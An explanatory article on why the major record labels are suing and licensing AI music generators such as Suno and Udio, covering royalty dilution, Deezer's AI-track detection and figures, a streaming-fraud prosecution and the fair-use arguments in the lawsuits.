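# Why major record labels are adopting generative AI, and whether it speeds the decline of human-performed music

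## Record companies, performers and AI music generators

Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group are the world's three largest record companies, known as the major labels. They control a large part of all commercial recordings and earn most of their money by licensing them to streaming services. In the past few years, AI music generators have entered their market. These models are trained on many recordings and can turn a short written request into a finished song, with voices and instruments. On 24 June 2024, all three labels sued the two best-known AI music companies, Suno and Udio, for copying recordings without permission. By December 2026, Warner had licensed music to both companies and Universal had licensed music to Udio, while Universal was still suing Suno and Sony was still suing both.

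The labels' change of course worries many musicians, because labels and performers share only some interests. A label that owns a recording can earn money when people play it and when an AI company pays to train a model on it, while a guitarist who lives on studio bookings depends on people hiring guitarists. The American Federation of Musicians, the main union for professional instrumentalists in the United States and Canada, supported the labels' lawsuits against AI music services in 2024. *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (2024), the announcement by the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' US trade body, includes an endorsement from the union's president. Two years later the union sued two of the labels, Universal and Warner. According to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music*, it alleges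 that they licensed its members' recordings for AI use without paying or crediting the players. Both labels have asked the court to dismiss the case.

### Two copyrights in one recorded song

A recorded song normally has two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody and lyrics, and usually belongs to the songwriters or their music publisher. The other covers the sound recording, meaning a particular recorded performance, and usually belongs to the label that paid for it. A band that records a cover makes a new sound recording and owes money only to the owners of the composition.

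The distinction between recordings and compositions came up early in the lawsuits, because the labels were suing as owners of recordings. They had used "Johnny B. Goode" as an example against Suno. According to Law360's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges To AI Music Suits*, Suno answered that countless recordings of that song exist and that the composition belongs to BMG Rights Management and Music Services Inc., neither of which was a plaintiff. Udio made the same point about Frank Sinatra's "My Way".

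A company that trains a model on such a recording copies both works, so to license everything it has to deal with both sets of owners. Each major label has a sister company that publishes songs, which sometimes makes this easier. When Universal settled with Udio, it licensed both recordings and publishing, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. But a song's publisher is often not the sister company of the label that released the recording, and independent publishers make their own decisions. One of them, Round Hill, filed its own suit against Suno in August 2026, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026).

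### Who gets paid, and for what

The featured artist, the performer whose name is on a recording, normally has a royalty contract. The label pays an advance and the recording costs, takes ownership of the recording or a long exclusive licence to it, and promises the artist a percentage of the recording's earnings. The label keeps that percentage until it has recovered the advance and, usually, some of the costs. Many artists never reach that point, so the advance is most of what they receive. For those who do, income rises and falls with the recording's earnings.

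Session musicians play or sing on other people's recordings, usually for a fee. They seldom own any part of the recording or have a contractual share of its streaming income. In the United States, a collective agreement between the musicians' union and the labels, the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, sets minimum fees for instrumentalists on the recordings it covers and provides for some later payments. The union's lawsuit concerns whether the agreement covers AI licences. US law also reserves 5 percent of certain internet and satellite radio royalties for backing singers and session players. These payments matter to some session musicians, but their living depends mainly on how often they are hired.

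Songwriters earn from the composition. Publishers and collecting societies collect money for them when somebody streams, broadcasts, publicly performs or reprints the song, and film and advertising companies pay separately to use it. A songwriter who does not perform has no automatic claim on the sound recording. One person can hold several of these roles. For example, a singer who writes her own songs earns from both copyrights and may also take session work.

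### How a generator produces a song

Suno and Udio disclose little about the internal design of their models, so the following explanation covers the general technique rather than either product.

A CD-quality recording stores 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second for each of two channels, or about 16 million numbers for a three-minute song. That is too many for a model to handle easily, so developers first train a compressor that turns each fraction of a second of sound into a few numerical codes, reducing the song to tens of thousands of codes. A matching decoder can turn the codes back into audio that sounds nearly the same.

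The developer then trains the main model on a large collection of these compressed recordings, along with text about them, such as genre, mood or lyrics. In one common design, the model repeatedly predicts the next code in a recording, and the training process adjusts it slightly to make its predictions more accurate. In another, called diffusion, the developer adds random noise to the compressed recordings and the model learns to remove it. In both designs, the model learns statistical patterns, such as which chords tend to follow one another in a country ballad, how a snare drum fits with a bass line, and how a singer stretches a vowel at the end of a phrase.

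To make a song, the user types a prompt. The model produces a new sequence of codes that fits both the prompt and the patterns it has learned, and the decoder turns that sequence into sound. The process is partly random, so the same prompt gives a different song each time. Nobody has to sing or play at this stage, because the model has already been trained on human performances.

It is now fairly clear roughly how much music Suno and Udio used to train their models. In complaints excerpted by the RIAA, the labels accuse both companies of copying "decades worth of the world's most popular sound recordings". The companies have conceded much of this. Suno acknowledged in court filings, quoted by Planet Money, that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Udio said that it had shown its program "a vast amount of different kinds of sound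 recordings", and that these presumably included the labels' own, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings*. Both companies argue that the copying was fair use, a defence in US law that permits some uses without the owner's consent.

### Suno and Udio

Suno is by far the more visible of the two. It says more than 100 million people have used it, and Axios reports that it had over 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue as of February 2026. Investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in June 2026. Seven months earlier, they had valued it at $2.45 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes 'landmark' deal with Suno*.

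In September 2026 Suno released v6, a new generation of models that accept text, audio, images and video as input. Users can ask in plain language for changes to a single lyric or chorus, but Suno blocks direct requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that the company had trained v6 on licensed Warner music and data from Suno's users, and had also drawn on what it learned from the earlier models. Universal and Sony object to this reliance on the earlier models and have sued over v6 as well, as Schwarzkopp (2026) reported in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*.

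Former researchers at Google DeepMind founded Udio, which opened to the public in April 2024. Since settling with Universal, Udio has been building what the industry calls a walled garden, a closed platform where users can make songs in the style of participating artists but cannot take them elsewhere. Its chief executive discussed the plan in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on 'walled gardens' in AI music* (May 2026). Suno lets paying users download their songs, within limits. The difference matters a good deal to human performers because only songs that leave the service can compete with theirs on Spotify.

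### Suing, licensing and building

A label that finds an AI company using its recordings can sue. In June 2024 the labels sued Suno and Udio, asking the courts to declare that the companies had infringed their rights, forbid further infringement and award damages. A label can also sell a training licence, which is permission to copy its recordings for training, sometimes along with permission to use artists' voices or names. Or it can build its own AI tools, normally with a technology company as partner.

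A label can pursue these options together. On the day of the lawsuits, the RIAA's chairman, Mitch Glazier, said that the industry was "already partnering and collaborating with responsible developers". Universal has since pursued all three at once. It settled with Udio on 29 October 2025 and licensed its music for a new service. Around the same time it formed an alliance with Stability AI, a British developer of generative models, to build music tools, as Hypebeast's *UMG and Udio Settle To Launch Licensed AI Music Platform in 2026* (2025) noted. It continued to sue Suno throughout. Warner moved faster toward licensing. On 19 November 2025 it announced a partnership with Stability AI and, about an hour later, a settlement and licence with Udio. It made a deal with Suno the next week.

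| Major label | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Sued June 2024; sued again September 2026; no licence | Sued June 2024; settled and licensed October 2025 |
| Sony | Sued June 2024; sued again September 2026; no licence | Sued June 2024; sued again July 2026; no licence |
| Warner | Sued June 2024; settled and licensed November 2025 | Sued June 2024; settled and licensed November 2025 |

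The second round of lawsuits adds to the first. The labels had used the original cases to inspect the companies' training data, found far more of their recordings there than they had listed, and asked to add them. Judges in both courts refused but left the labels free to bring separate cases. Sony therefore sued Udio again on 20 July 2026, over 30,117 recordings, and Universal and Sony sued Suno again on 18 September, over 60,202, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

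The original cases also continue. In October 2026 Universal and Sony asked a court to make DistroKid, which delivers independent musicians' tracks to streaming services, disclose information about the scale of AI-generated music (Houghton, *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*, 2026). On 1 December a judge in New York gave Udio until 18 December to hand Sony a sample of its users' prompts and the resulting output, according to Bot Mutiny's report on the docket, *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026).

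### What "decline" can mean

Human-performed music is music in which people sang or played the parts that listeners hear, whatever software they used to record or edit it. Its decline could mean a fall in its share of new tracks, listening or revenue, or in the amount of paid work for performers. People arguing about AI music often switch between these meanings, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

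The streaming service Deezer says it receives about 90,000 wholly machine-made tracks a day, roughly half of all new uploads, according to a figure from *The Economist* cited in *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik* (Stenlund, 2026). If that is right, Deezer also receives about 90,000 other tracks a day. The human share of uploads can therefore halve without anyone recording less. The other tracks are not all human-performed in the strict sense either, since producers of dance music and hip-hop were programming drums and keyboards long before anyone could generate a whole song.

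AI-generated music's share of uploads can differ from its share of listening, because uploading a track costs almost nothing and the track may never find an audience. A service could receive mostly AI-generated tracks while its subscribers still play mostly human performers. In principle, a few popular AI-generated tracks could also account for a noticeable share of listening but a tiny share of uploads.

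Revenue is only loosely tied to listening. Streaming services generally pool subscription income and divide part of it according to plays, so any AI-generated track that earns royalties draws them from the same pool as other tracks. But services can refuse to pay for plays they judge fraudulent, and those plays need not take money from performers. AI companies can also earn money outside the pool. Suno's $300 million a year comes largely from people who pay to make songs, so its growth could raise AI's share of music spending without changing what people stream.

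Paid work for performers is the hardest of the four to track from public figures, and probably the one that matters most to session musicians. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos, then finishes the songs with his producers. A song made that way can be released as human-performed music and counted that way in uploads, listening and revenue. But if Gatie would otherwise have hired a guitarist for the demo, the guitarist loses a day's pay. The Music Workers Alliance, which represents independent musicians, warned in 2024 that generated music could displace its members in record production and in scoring for film, video and television. Some of that work never appears on a streaming service under the player's name, so it could decline for some time before the loss showed up in charts or royalty statements.

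## How AI-generated tracks cut into streaming royalties

Streaming royalties are easier to track than studio bookings, because services divide the money by a known rule. Most use the pro-rata method. A service sets aside a percentage of its revenue as a royalty pool for sound recordings, and each recording earns

R × s/S

where R is the royalty pool for the month, s is the recording's streams and S is all streams on the service. Songwriters and publishers are paid from separate money, which collecting societies divide in much the same way.

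Suppose a service has $100 million to share out in a month when its subscribers play 20 billion songs. Each stream earns half a cent, so a recording with 2 million streams earns $10,000. The table shows the effect of AI-generated tracks taking 1 percent and then 10 percent of all streams while the pool stays the same. The label in the last two columns has 30 percent of the remaining streams.

| AI-generated share of streams | Paid to AI-generated tracks | Paid to all other recordings | Paid to the label | Label's loss |
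|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 million | $30 million | $0 |
| 1% | $1 million | $99 million | $29.7 million | $0.3 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $90 million | $27 million | $3 million |

This fall in what existing recordings earn is known as dilution, a term the labels also use in their legal arguments. It can happen without anyone listening less to human performers. If the AI-generated tracks in the last row added to existing listening, total streams would rise to about 22.2 billion, and the recording with 2 million streams would earn $9,000 instead of $10,000 despite keeping all its streams. If people played AI-generated tracks in place of other music, the rate per stream would stay the same, and only the recordings they stopped playing would lose income. A label full of pop stars might then lose very little, while a pianist who records study music could lose a lot.

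The example also assumes that AI-generated music brings in no new subscribers. If AI tracks took 10 percent of the pool, it would have to grow by about 11 percent for other tracks to earn as much as before. A label might recover some of its loss through licence fees from AI companies, which come from outside the pool.

The formula does not include the number of tracks on the service. A track that nobody plays earns no royalties and does not reduce anyone else's.

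### What Deezer receives

Deezer, a Paris-based streaming service much smaller than Spotify, has run an AI detector on new music since January 2025 and publishes the results every few months. The figures below come from its own announcements, including *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), a November 2025 release (Deezer, 2025), and *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). The latest figures are from *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

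| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of new tracks | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | 10% | not given |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | about 0.5% |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | not given |
| January 2026 | about 60,000 | 39% | up to 3% |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| July 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |
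| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Dividing the daily counts of AI-generated tracks by their shares of deliveries gives a rough total for all the music Deezer receives. That total rose from about 100,000 tracks a day at the start of 2025 to about 180,000 in mid-2026, and AI-generated tracks account for nearly all of the growth. The number of other tracks has stayed between 75,000 and 100,000 a day, so these figures don't show that people are releasing less music of their own.

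### How Deezer recognises an AI-generated track

The detector relies on traces that a generator leaves in its audio. Most decoders turn codes back into sound with layers that stretch the signal in fixed steps. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), written partly at Deezer's research group, explains that this stretching adds faint peaks of energy at predictable frequencies. The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on the music. In earlier experiments described in the paper, decoders of the same design produced peaks in the same places even after training on different recordings.

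A detector finds the peaks by averaging the track's frequencies over its whole length, subtracting the smooth part of the resulting curve and comparing the remainder with the pattern it has learned. A simple detector of this kind was right more than 99 percent of the time. Deezer describes its own tool in similar terms and says it can also identify which model made a track.

If the real music in such a detector's training data were mostly classical and the generated music mostly rap, the detector might simply learn to recognise classical music. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), researchers avoided this by running real recordings through the compressors and decoders that music models use, so that the real and artificial examples contained the same music and differed only in the traces left by the decoder.

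According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the company's detection tool misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. Deezer receives roughly 90,000 non-AI tracks each day, so the tool could wrongly flag up to nine of them daily.

It is less clear how well Deezer's tool works on altered audio. Dugelay and colleagues report that existing detectors, including commercial ones, do far worse after simple changes to a track. Their own detector handles speed changes almost perfectly because it uses a logarithmic frequency scale, on which a speed change shifts the whole pattern without distorting it. Deezer's tool also targets only fully AI-generated music and does not usually tag songs that are only partly AI-generated, so its count of AI-generated music is more likely to be too low than too high.

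### How much of it people play

Most of the AI-generated tracks that reach Deezer each day are never streamed there, and bots account for much of the streaming of the rest. Deezer (2026) reported in January that up to 85 percent of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, depending on the month, compared with 8 percent of streams across the whole catalogue. Deezer was still citing the 85 percent figure in October and has not published a rate for 2026.

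If the 85 percent fraud rate still holds, genuine listening to AI-generated tracks makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams. In the $100 million example, those tracks would collect roughly $150,000 to $450,000 a month, and the label with 30 percent of the streams of other music would lose $45,000 to $135,000 of its $30 million. The 85 percent may describe only the worst month, so the share of genuine listening could be higher, but it would stay below 1 percent even if only 70 percent of the AI-generated tracks' streams were fraudulent. AI-generated tracks, which are about half of Deezer's new tracks, therefore seem to receive less than 1 percent of its royalties.

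AI-generated tracks' share of streams rose from about 0.5 percent in September 2025 to as much as 3 percent by January 2026. It has apparently stayed between 1 and 3 percent since, while daily uploads have grown by half. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) likewise found no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads. But the trend is uncertain, because the share could have doubled and still be within that 1 to 3 percent range.

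Deezer is also unusual in keeping AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, a policy it credits for the low share. Spotify has no such blanket rule, and The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reported that AI-generated bands were drawing millions of streams there.

Of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). This is a loose measure, since one track among thousands is enough to count. Still, it suggests that AI-generated music reaches many ordinary listeners on other services, and that Deezer's figures may understate dilution there.

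Some forecasts are much higher. Deezer's announcements regularly cite a study by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, which estimated that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues were at risk by 2028. If that loss came entirely through a pro-rata pool, AI-generated tracks would need about a quarter of all paid streams. Deezer has not published a share of streams close to that, although creators also earn money outside streaming.

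### Streaming fraud as a business

The pro-rata method makes fraud profitable because an account can draw far more from the pool than its subscription adds. At half a cent per stream, an account that plays 636 songs a day generates about $95 in royalties a month, many times the price of a standard subscription.

In October 2017, Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, emailed himself a calculation of what he could earn by using bots to stream songs, according to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith*. He reckoned that he had 1,040 bot-controlled accounts and that each could stream 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440. At his estimate of half a cent per stream, this would bring in over $1.2 million a year.

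Smith's main difficulty was finding enough songs. Streaming services become suspicious when an obscure song suddenly gets an enormous number of plays, so he needed to spread his streams across many songs. "We need to get a TON of songs fast," he wrote to two associates in December 2018. His own catalogue was far too small. He had tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs.

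Smith got the songs he needed from the chief executive of an AI music company. Under a February 2019 contract, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15 percent of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. At the minimum payment, 10,000 songs would cost 20 cents each. Spread over that many songs, his 661,440 daily streams would average only 66 plays per song a day. By June 2019 Smith was reporting income of about $110,000 a month.

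This fraud began years before Suno and Udio existed. It did not require good music, and the supplier himself called the songs "instant music". Generators have since become much better and are open to anyone, so a fraudster no longer needs a private supplier.

Prosecutors charged Smith in 2024, alleging that he had obtained more than $10 million. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8 million (The Washington Times, 2026). Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had sought closer to four years. His was the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

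Under the formula, the $8 million Smith took over several years would otherwise have gone to everyone else with music on the largest services. His lawyers argued that the scheme had no real effect on any artist or songwriter. Most of them would indeed have lost too little to notice.

AI-generated tracks probably account for a minority of streaming fraud, at least on Deezer. They make up at most 3 percent of streams there, and at most 85 percent of those are fraudulent, so fraudulent streams of AI tracks are at most about 2.6 percent of all streams. Since Deezer found fraud in 8 percent of its streams in 2025, roughly two thirds or more of the fraud must have involved other recordings.

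### What streaming services can do

The most direct remedy is to exclude fraudulent streams from both s and S when calculating royalties, so that everyone else is paid as if the bots had never played anything. In the example, ignoring 8 percent of streams would protect about $8 million a month. On Deezer's figures, that is far more than genuine listening to AI-generated tracks costs. But this only works for fraud that a service catches, and Smith kept going for years after a distributor and a streaming service challenged him.

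Services can also try to make fraud more expensive. The Next Web's *From AI deals to streaming fraud* reports that Apple Music flagged about 2 billion fraudulent streams in 2025, worth roughly $10 million at half a cent each, and has since doubled its penalties.

Removing tracks often saves less money, though it sounds more drastic. Spotify took down more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months, a period when, according to the law firm Venable (2026), generative AI was growing and shaping events. In October 2026, Stenlund gave this figure as the total for the past year, but Spotify had announced it in September 2025. The total also includes duplicates and other mass uploads, so it is not a count of AI-generated music.

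In July 2026 Deezer said it would start removing AI-generated tracks used for fraud, along with any that had gone six months without a stream. The first rule should protect royalties directly, because a scheme like Smith's depends on a large stock of songs. Deleting tracks that nobody plays leaves royalties unchanged, so the second rule mainly tidies the catalogue.

Keeping AI-generated tracks out of recommendations is meant to reduce genuine listening to them, which fraud controls do not address. By August 2026, Deezer had excluded more than 42 million of these tracks from its recommendations, and it plans to let users hide AI-generated music from search results by the end of the year. The exclusion probably reduces listening, since many people play whatever a service suggests. But Deezer has not published a comparison with users who still received these recommendations, so the size of the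 effect is unknown.

Some services have changed who qualifies for payment. Spotify pays no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams a year, which makes it less worthwhile to upload thousands of songs that each get a few plays. The rule would not have stopped Smith, whose 661,440 daily streams come to about 241 million a year, enough for about 240,000 songs to reach the threshold. It also denies human beginners their first royalties and passes the money to more popular recordings, including those of the major labels. Deezer's payment model favours artists with at least 1,000 streams a month and 500 different listeners, according to AI Musicpreneur. The listener requirement is harder to meet with a small number of accounts.

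A more thorough reform would divide each subscriber's money only among the recordings that person plays. Take two subscribers who each contribute $7 a month to the pool. One plays a folk singer 100 times, and the other leaves AI-generated background music running for 900 plays. Under the pro-rata method, the singer gets $1.40 and the background music gets $12.60. Under the reform, each would get $7.

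This would make Smith's scheme unprofitable, because a bot account could never earn more in royalties than its subscription fee. SoundCloud has paid some independent artists this way since 2021, but most large services still pool their subscribers' money. The method offers much less protection against AI-generated tracks that people choose to play. If every subscriber gave a tenth of their plays to such tracks, the tracks would collect a tenth of the money under either system.

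## What the labels' lawsuits are worth to them

The labels argue that Suno and Udio needed permission to train on their recordings, partly because the resulting tracks dilute what those recordings earn. If the courts agree, Suno could in theory owe more than investors think the company is worth. If they don't, AI companies may be able to train on the labels' music for free, and the labels will have much less to sell them.

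### What the labels claim

The original lawsuits accused Suno of copying 662 songs and Udio of copying 1,670, according to Insurance Journal (2024). These songs were only a sample of the alleged copying. Now that Warner has settled, the first case against Suno covers 560 recordings.

The labels' central claim is that the owner of a recording has the exclusive right to copy it, and that Suno made copies when it downloaded recordings and prepared them for training. Suno (2026) admitted in its answer of 1 September that it had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings, including audio from YouTube. But it denies that this was unlawful and says it doesn't know whether the labels own the recordings they list.

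The labels do not currently claim that the songs Suno produces are themselves infringing. US copyright in a sound recording protects only the recorded sounds, so anyone may imitate a recording with new sounds, however closely, though imitating the melody or lyrics can still infringe the composition. The labels instead use Suno's output as evidence of what the model was trained on. UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which Universal and Sony filed together, describes 29 outputs in the style of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", some with nearly the same melody. The labels had supplied the original lyrics, so the test doesn't show what an ordinary user would get. Another output is stronger evidence, because it opened with the audio tag of a producer called CashMoneyAP, whom the prompt had not mentioned. Suno's admissions have made this kind of evidence less important than it was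 in 2024.

### Fair use

Suno's main defence is that any copying took place in a technical process the public never sees and led to a new product that doesn't infringe. A similar argument succeeded in 1992, when a federal appeals court allowed the game developer Accolade to copy Sega's code to make games for Sega's console. Accolade's games contained almost none of that code, though they competed with Sega's. But Accolade was looking for functional details that copyright doesn't protect, while the labels say Suno wanted the expressive qualities of their recordings, which are protected.

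US courts weigh four factors when deciding whether a use is fair. The first is the purpose of the use, particularly whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the original. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original will usually count against fair use. The labels argue that Suno's songs exist to entertain people, as theirs do, and that Suno has advertised its output as "radio-quality music".

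Suno can cite two rulings from June 2025, in which Judge William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, and Judge Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, found that training language models on books was highly transformative. But a language model can write code or summarise a contract as well as produce a novel, while a music generator mainly makes music. This makes it easier for the labels to argue that Suno's use of their recordings has the same purpose as the recordings themselves.

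The second factor, the nature of the copied work, favours the labels because music is creative, but it seldom decides a case. The third is how much was copied, and Suno took whole recordings. UMG Recordings quotes a 2015 ruling on Google's book-scanning project to show that extensive copying counts against fair use. But Google won that case despite scanning entire books, because its search tool needed the full text and showed readers only snippets. Suno can similarly argue that a model can't learn how songs are built from a few seconds of each.

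The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the original work. The labels have the most to gain on this factor, and the judges disagree about it.

### Whether flooding the market counts as harm

The labels describe several kinds of harm. An advertising agency could generate something similar to one of their recordings for almost nothing instead of licensing it. AI companies could stop paying for training licences. Generated music could also take listeners and royalties from human-performed music through sheer volume. Suno's $24 monthly plan allows 2,000 songs, or about 1.2 cents each, and the labels say that some of its output has had more than 5 million streams.

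Suno's lawyers replied in a 2024 filing that "what the major record labels really don't want is competition" (quoted in The Space Lab's *AI Music Startup Suno Hits Back Hard at Record Labels*, 2024). Copyright stops people from copying a work but does not protect its owner from rivals. A new surf band may copy the Beach Boys' sound and take their listeners without owing them anything, provided it makes its own recording. By this argument, if a Suno song is equally lawful, the sales it takes from older recordings should not count as harm under copyright law.

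The labels can reasonably answer that, unlike the surf band, Suno needed to copy millions of recordings to get started. The court has to decide whether that copying was fair, and it can consider the competition the copying made possible, even if each new song is lawful.

The US Copyright Office broadly took this view in a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. It said the fourth fair use factor covers dilution as well as direct substitution, and gave diluted royalty pools as an example. The Office acknowledged that this was uncharted territory, and its opinion does not bind judges. It also thought lost licensing income should count where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop.

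Alsup rejected dilution the following month. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because no schoolchild can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He thought dilution would often be enough to defeat a fair use defence. Meta still won the case before him, because the authors suing it had produced no meaningful evidence that its model was diluting the market for their books.

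| | Does dilution count? | Do lost training fees count? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright Office, May 2025 | Yes | Yes, where a market exists or is likely | Advice only |
| Alsup, June 2025 | No | No | Training on books was fair use |
| Chhabria, June 2025 | Yes, with evidence | No | Meta won for lack of evidence |

In a third case, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February 2025 against a company that had trained its research tool on a rival's legal summaries, but that tool did not generate text. As of October 2025, these were still the only three US fair use decisions on AI training, according to *Judge Saylor grants extension in UMG v. Suno* (2025), a post on the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. None of them binds the courts hearing the labels' cases. More recently, Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that a California judge appeared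 open at a hearing to Anthropic's argument that training on song lyrics is fair use.

Chhabria's approach probably gives the labels their best chance of winning on dilution, and they are better placed to use it than the authors were. Nobody knows how many sales a novelist loses to generated novels, but on a streaming service with a pro-rata pool, the labels can calculate how much each paid stream of an AI-generated track takes from other recordings. They can also ask the court to consider future harm, since the fourth fair-use factor covers what would happen if the copying became widespread.

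The current loss looks small, however. Deezer's figures suggest that AI-generated tracks receive less than 1 percent of its royalties. In their second complaint against Suno, the labels instead cite Deezer's finding that these tracks make up more than half of daily uploads, which is weak evidence of lost income. They also need to separate Suno's share from that of other generators, which may be why they want data from DistroKid.

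Chhabria suggested that generated books would probably barely reduce Agatha Christie's sales but might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. The labels own many of the most popular recordings, so they may be suing over the music that is hardest to replace. A session pianist or a new songwriter could have a better argument about dilution but far less money to spend on proving it.

### The YouTube claim

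The labels' other claim is about how Suno obtained its audio. YouTube gives each video a visible page address and a hidden address for the media file. It scrambles the hidden address with a formula that changes from time to time, which the labels call a rolling cipher. Suno admits it used a program called YT-DLP to obtain audio from YouTube. The labels say this program got around the cipher to download the files, a practice known as stream-ripping.

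US law forbids bypassing technical measures that control *access* to a copyrighted work, but not those that only control *copying*. It does restrict the sale of tools for bypassing copying controls. Suno argues that YouTube's cipher can only be a copying control, because anyone can already play the music there for free.

The judge in Boston, F. Dennis Saylor IV, allowed the claim to go ahead on 18 August 2026. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, Saylor (2026) relied partly on cases about encrypted DVDs. Courts in those cases found that unlocking a disc with unauthorised software bypasses an access control, even though someone who buys the disc may watch it on a licensed player. Saylor contrasted this with locking the back door of a house whose front door has no lock, which does not really control access. On the labels' account, YouTube's own player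 is the only authorised means of access, so the cipher is more like the DVD encryption.

Saylor has not decided whether that account is right. He noted that YT-DLP might use a key that YouTube issues, in which case Suno might not have bypassed anything. In New York, Judge Alvin Hellerstein had already let Sony pursue a similar claim against Udio, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026).

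This claim could succeed even if training is fair use. The labels argue that fair use is no defence to bypassing an access control, and they quote a 2024 appeals court opinion that fair use has never guaranteed access to a work by the user's preferred method. The Anthropic case shows how much the source of the training data can matter. Alsup approved of the training but not of the library of pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The labels asked to add their YouTube claim a few weeks later (Music Business Worldwide, *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*, 2026).

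The labels' cases differ from Anthropic's in ways that limit the comparison. Anthropic's settlement covered ordinary copyright infringement of works downloaded from pirate sites, whereas the labels had put their recordings on YouTube themselves. Damages for bypassing a technical control are also much lower, at most $2,500 per act.

### How much money is at stake

A copyright owner who wins in the United States can ask for either actual losses and the infringer's profits, or statutory damages. The court or jury sets statutory damages for each infringed work, usually between $750 and $30,000. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum can fall to $200 if it was innocent. These limits do not depend on the number of copies or plays.

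At $150,000 per recording, the maximum is $84 million for the 560 recordings in the first suit and about $9 billion for the 60,202 in the second. The table also includes $3,000 per work, roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay for each book.

| Amount per recording | First suit (560) | Second suit (60,202) |
|---|---|---|
| $200, innocent infringement | $112,000 | $12 million |
| $750, usual minimum | $420,000 | $45 million |
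| $3,000, Anthropic settlement | $1.7 million | $181 million |
| $30,000, usual maximum | $16.8 million | $1.8 billion |
| $150,000, wilful maximum | $84 million | $9.0 billion |

The YouTube claim would add at most $1.4 million in the first suit and about $150 million in the second, assuming one act of stream-ripping per recording. If Suno won on fair use and lost only on that claim, the labels could win at most about a sixtieth of the copyright figure.

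An award of $9 billion is very unlikely, because the labels would have to prove that they own every recording and that the infringement was wilful, and then receive the maximum for each one. On wilfulness, UMG Recordings quotes Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor in Suno, who described lawsuits from the labels as "the risk we had to underwrite". He also said he probably wouldn't have invested if the company had started out with label deals. This suggests that Suno's backers knew a lawsuit was likely, but a company can expect to be sued and still honestly believe it is acting lawfully.

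Suno also claims innocent infringement and accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music. If a court accepted the misuse argument, the labels could not enforce the misused copyrights while the misuse continued.

Sony's second suit against Udio covers 30,117 recordings, with maximum damages of about $4.5 billion. Neither Udio nor Suno could pay the largest potential awards. Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026, and its $5.4 billion valuation is investors' estimate of the company's worth, not cash it holds.

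### Suno's defeat in Germany

Suno has already lost one case. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, sued it over six compositions, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". A Munich court largely upheld GEMA's claims on 31 July 2026, according to *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

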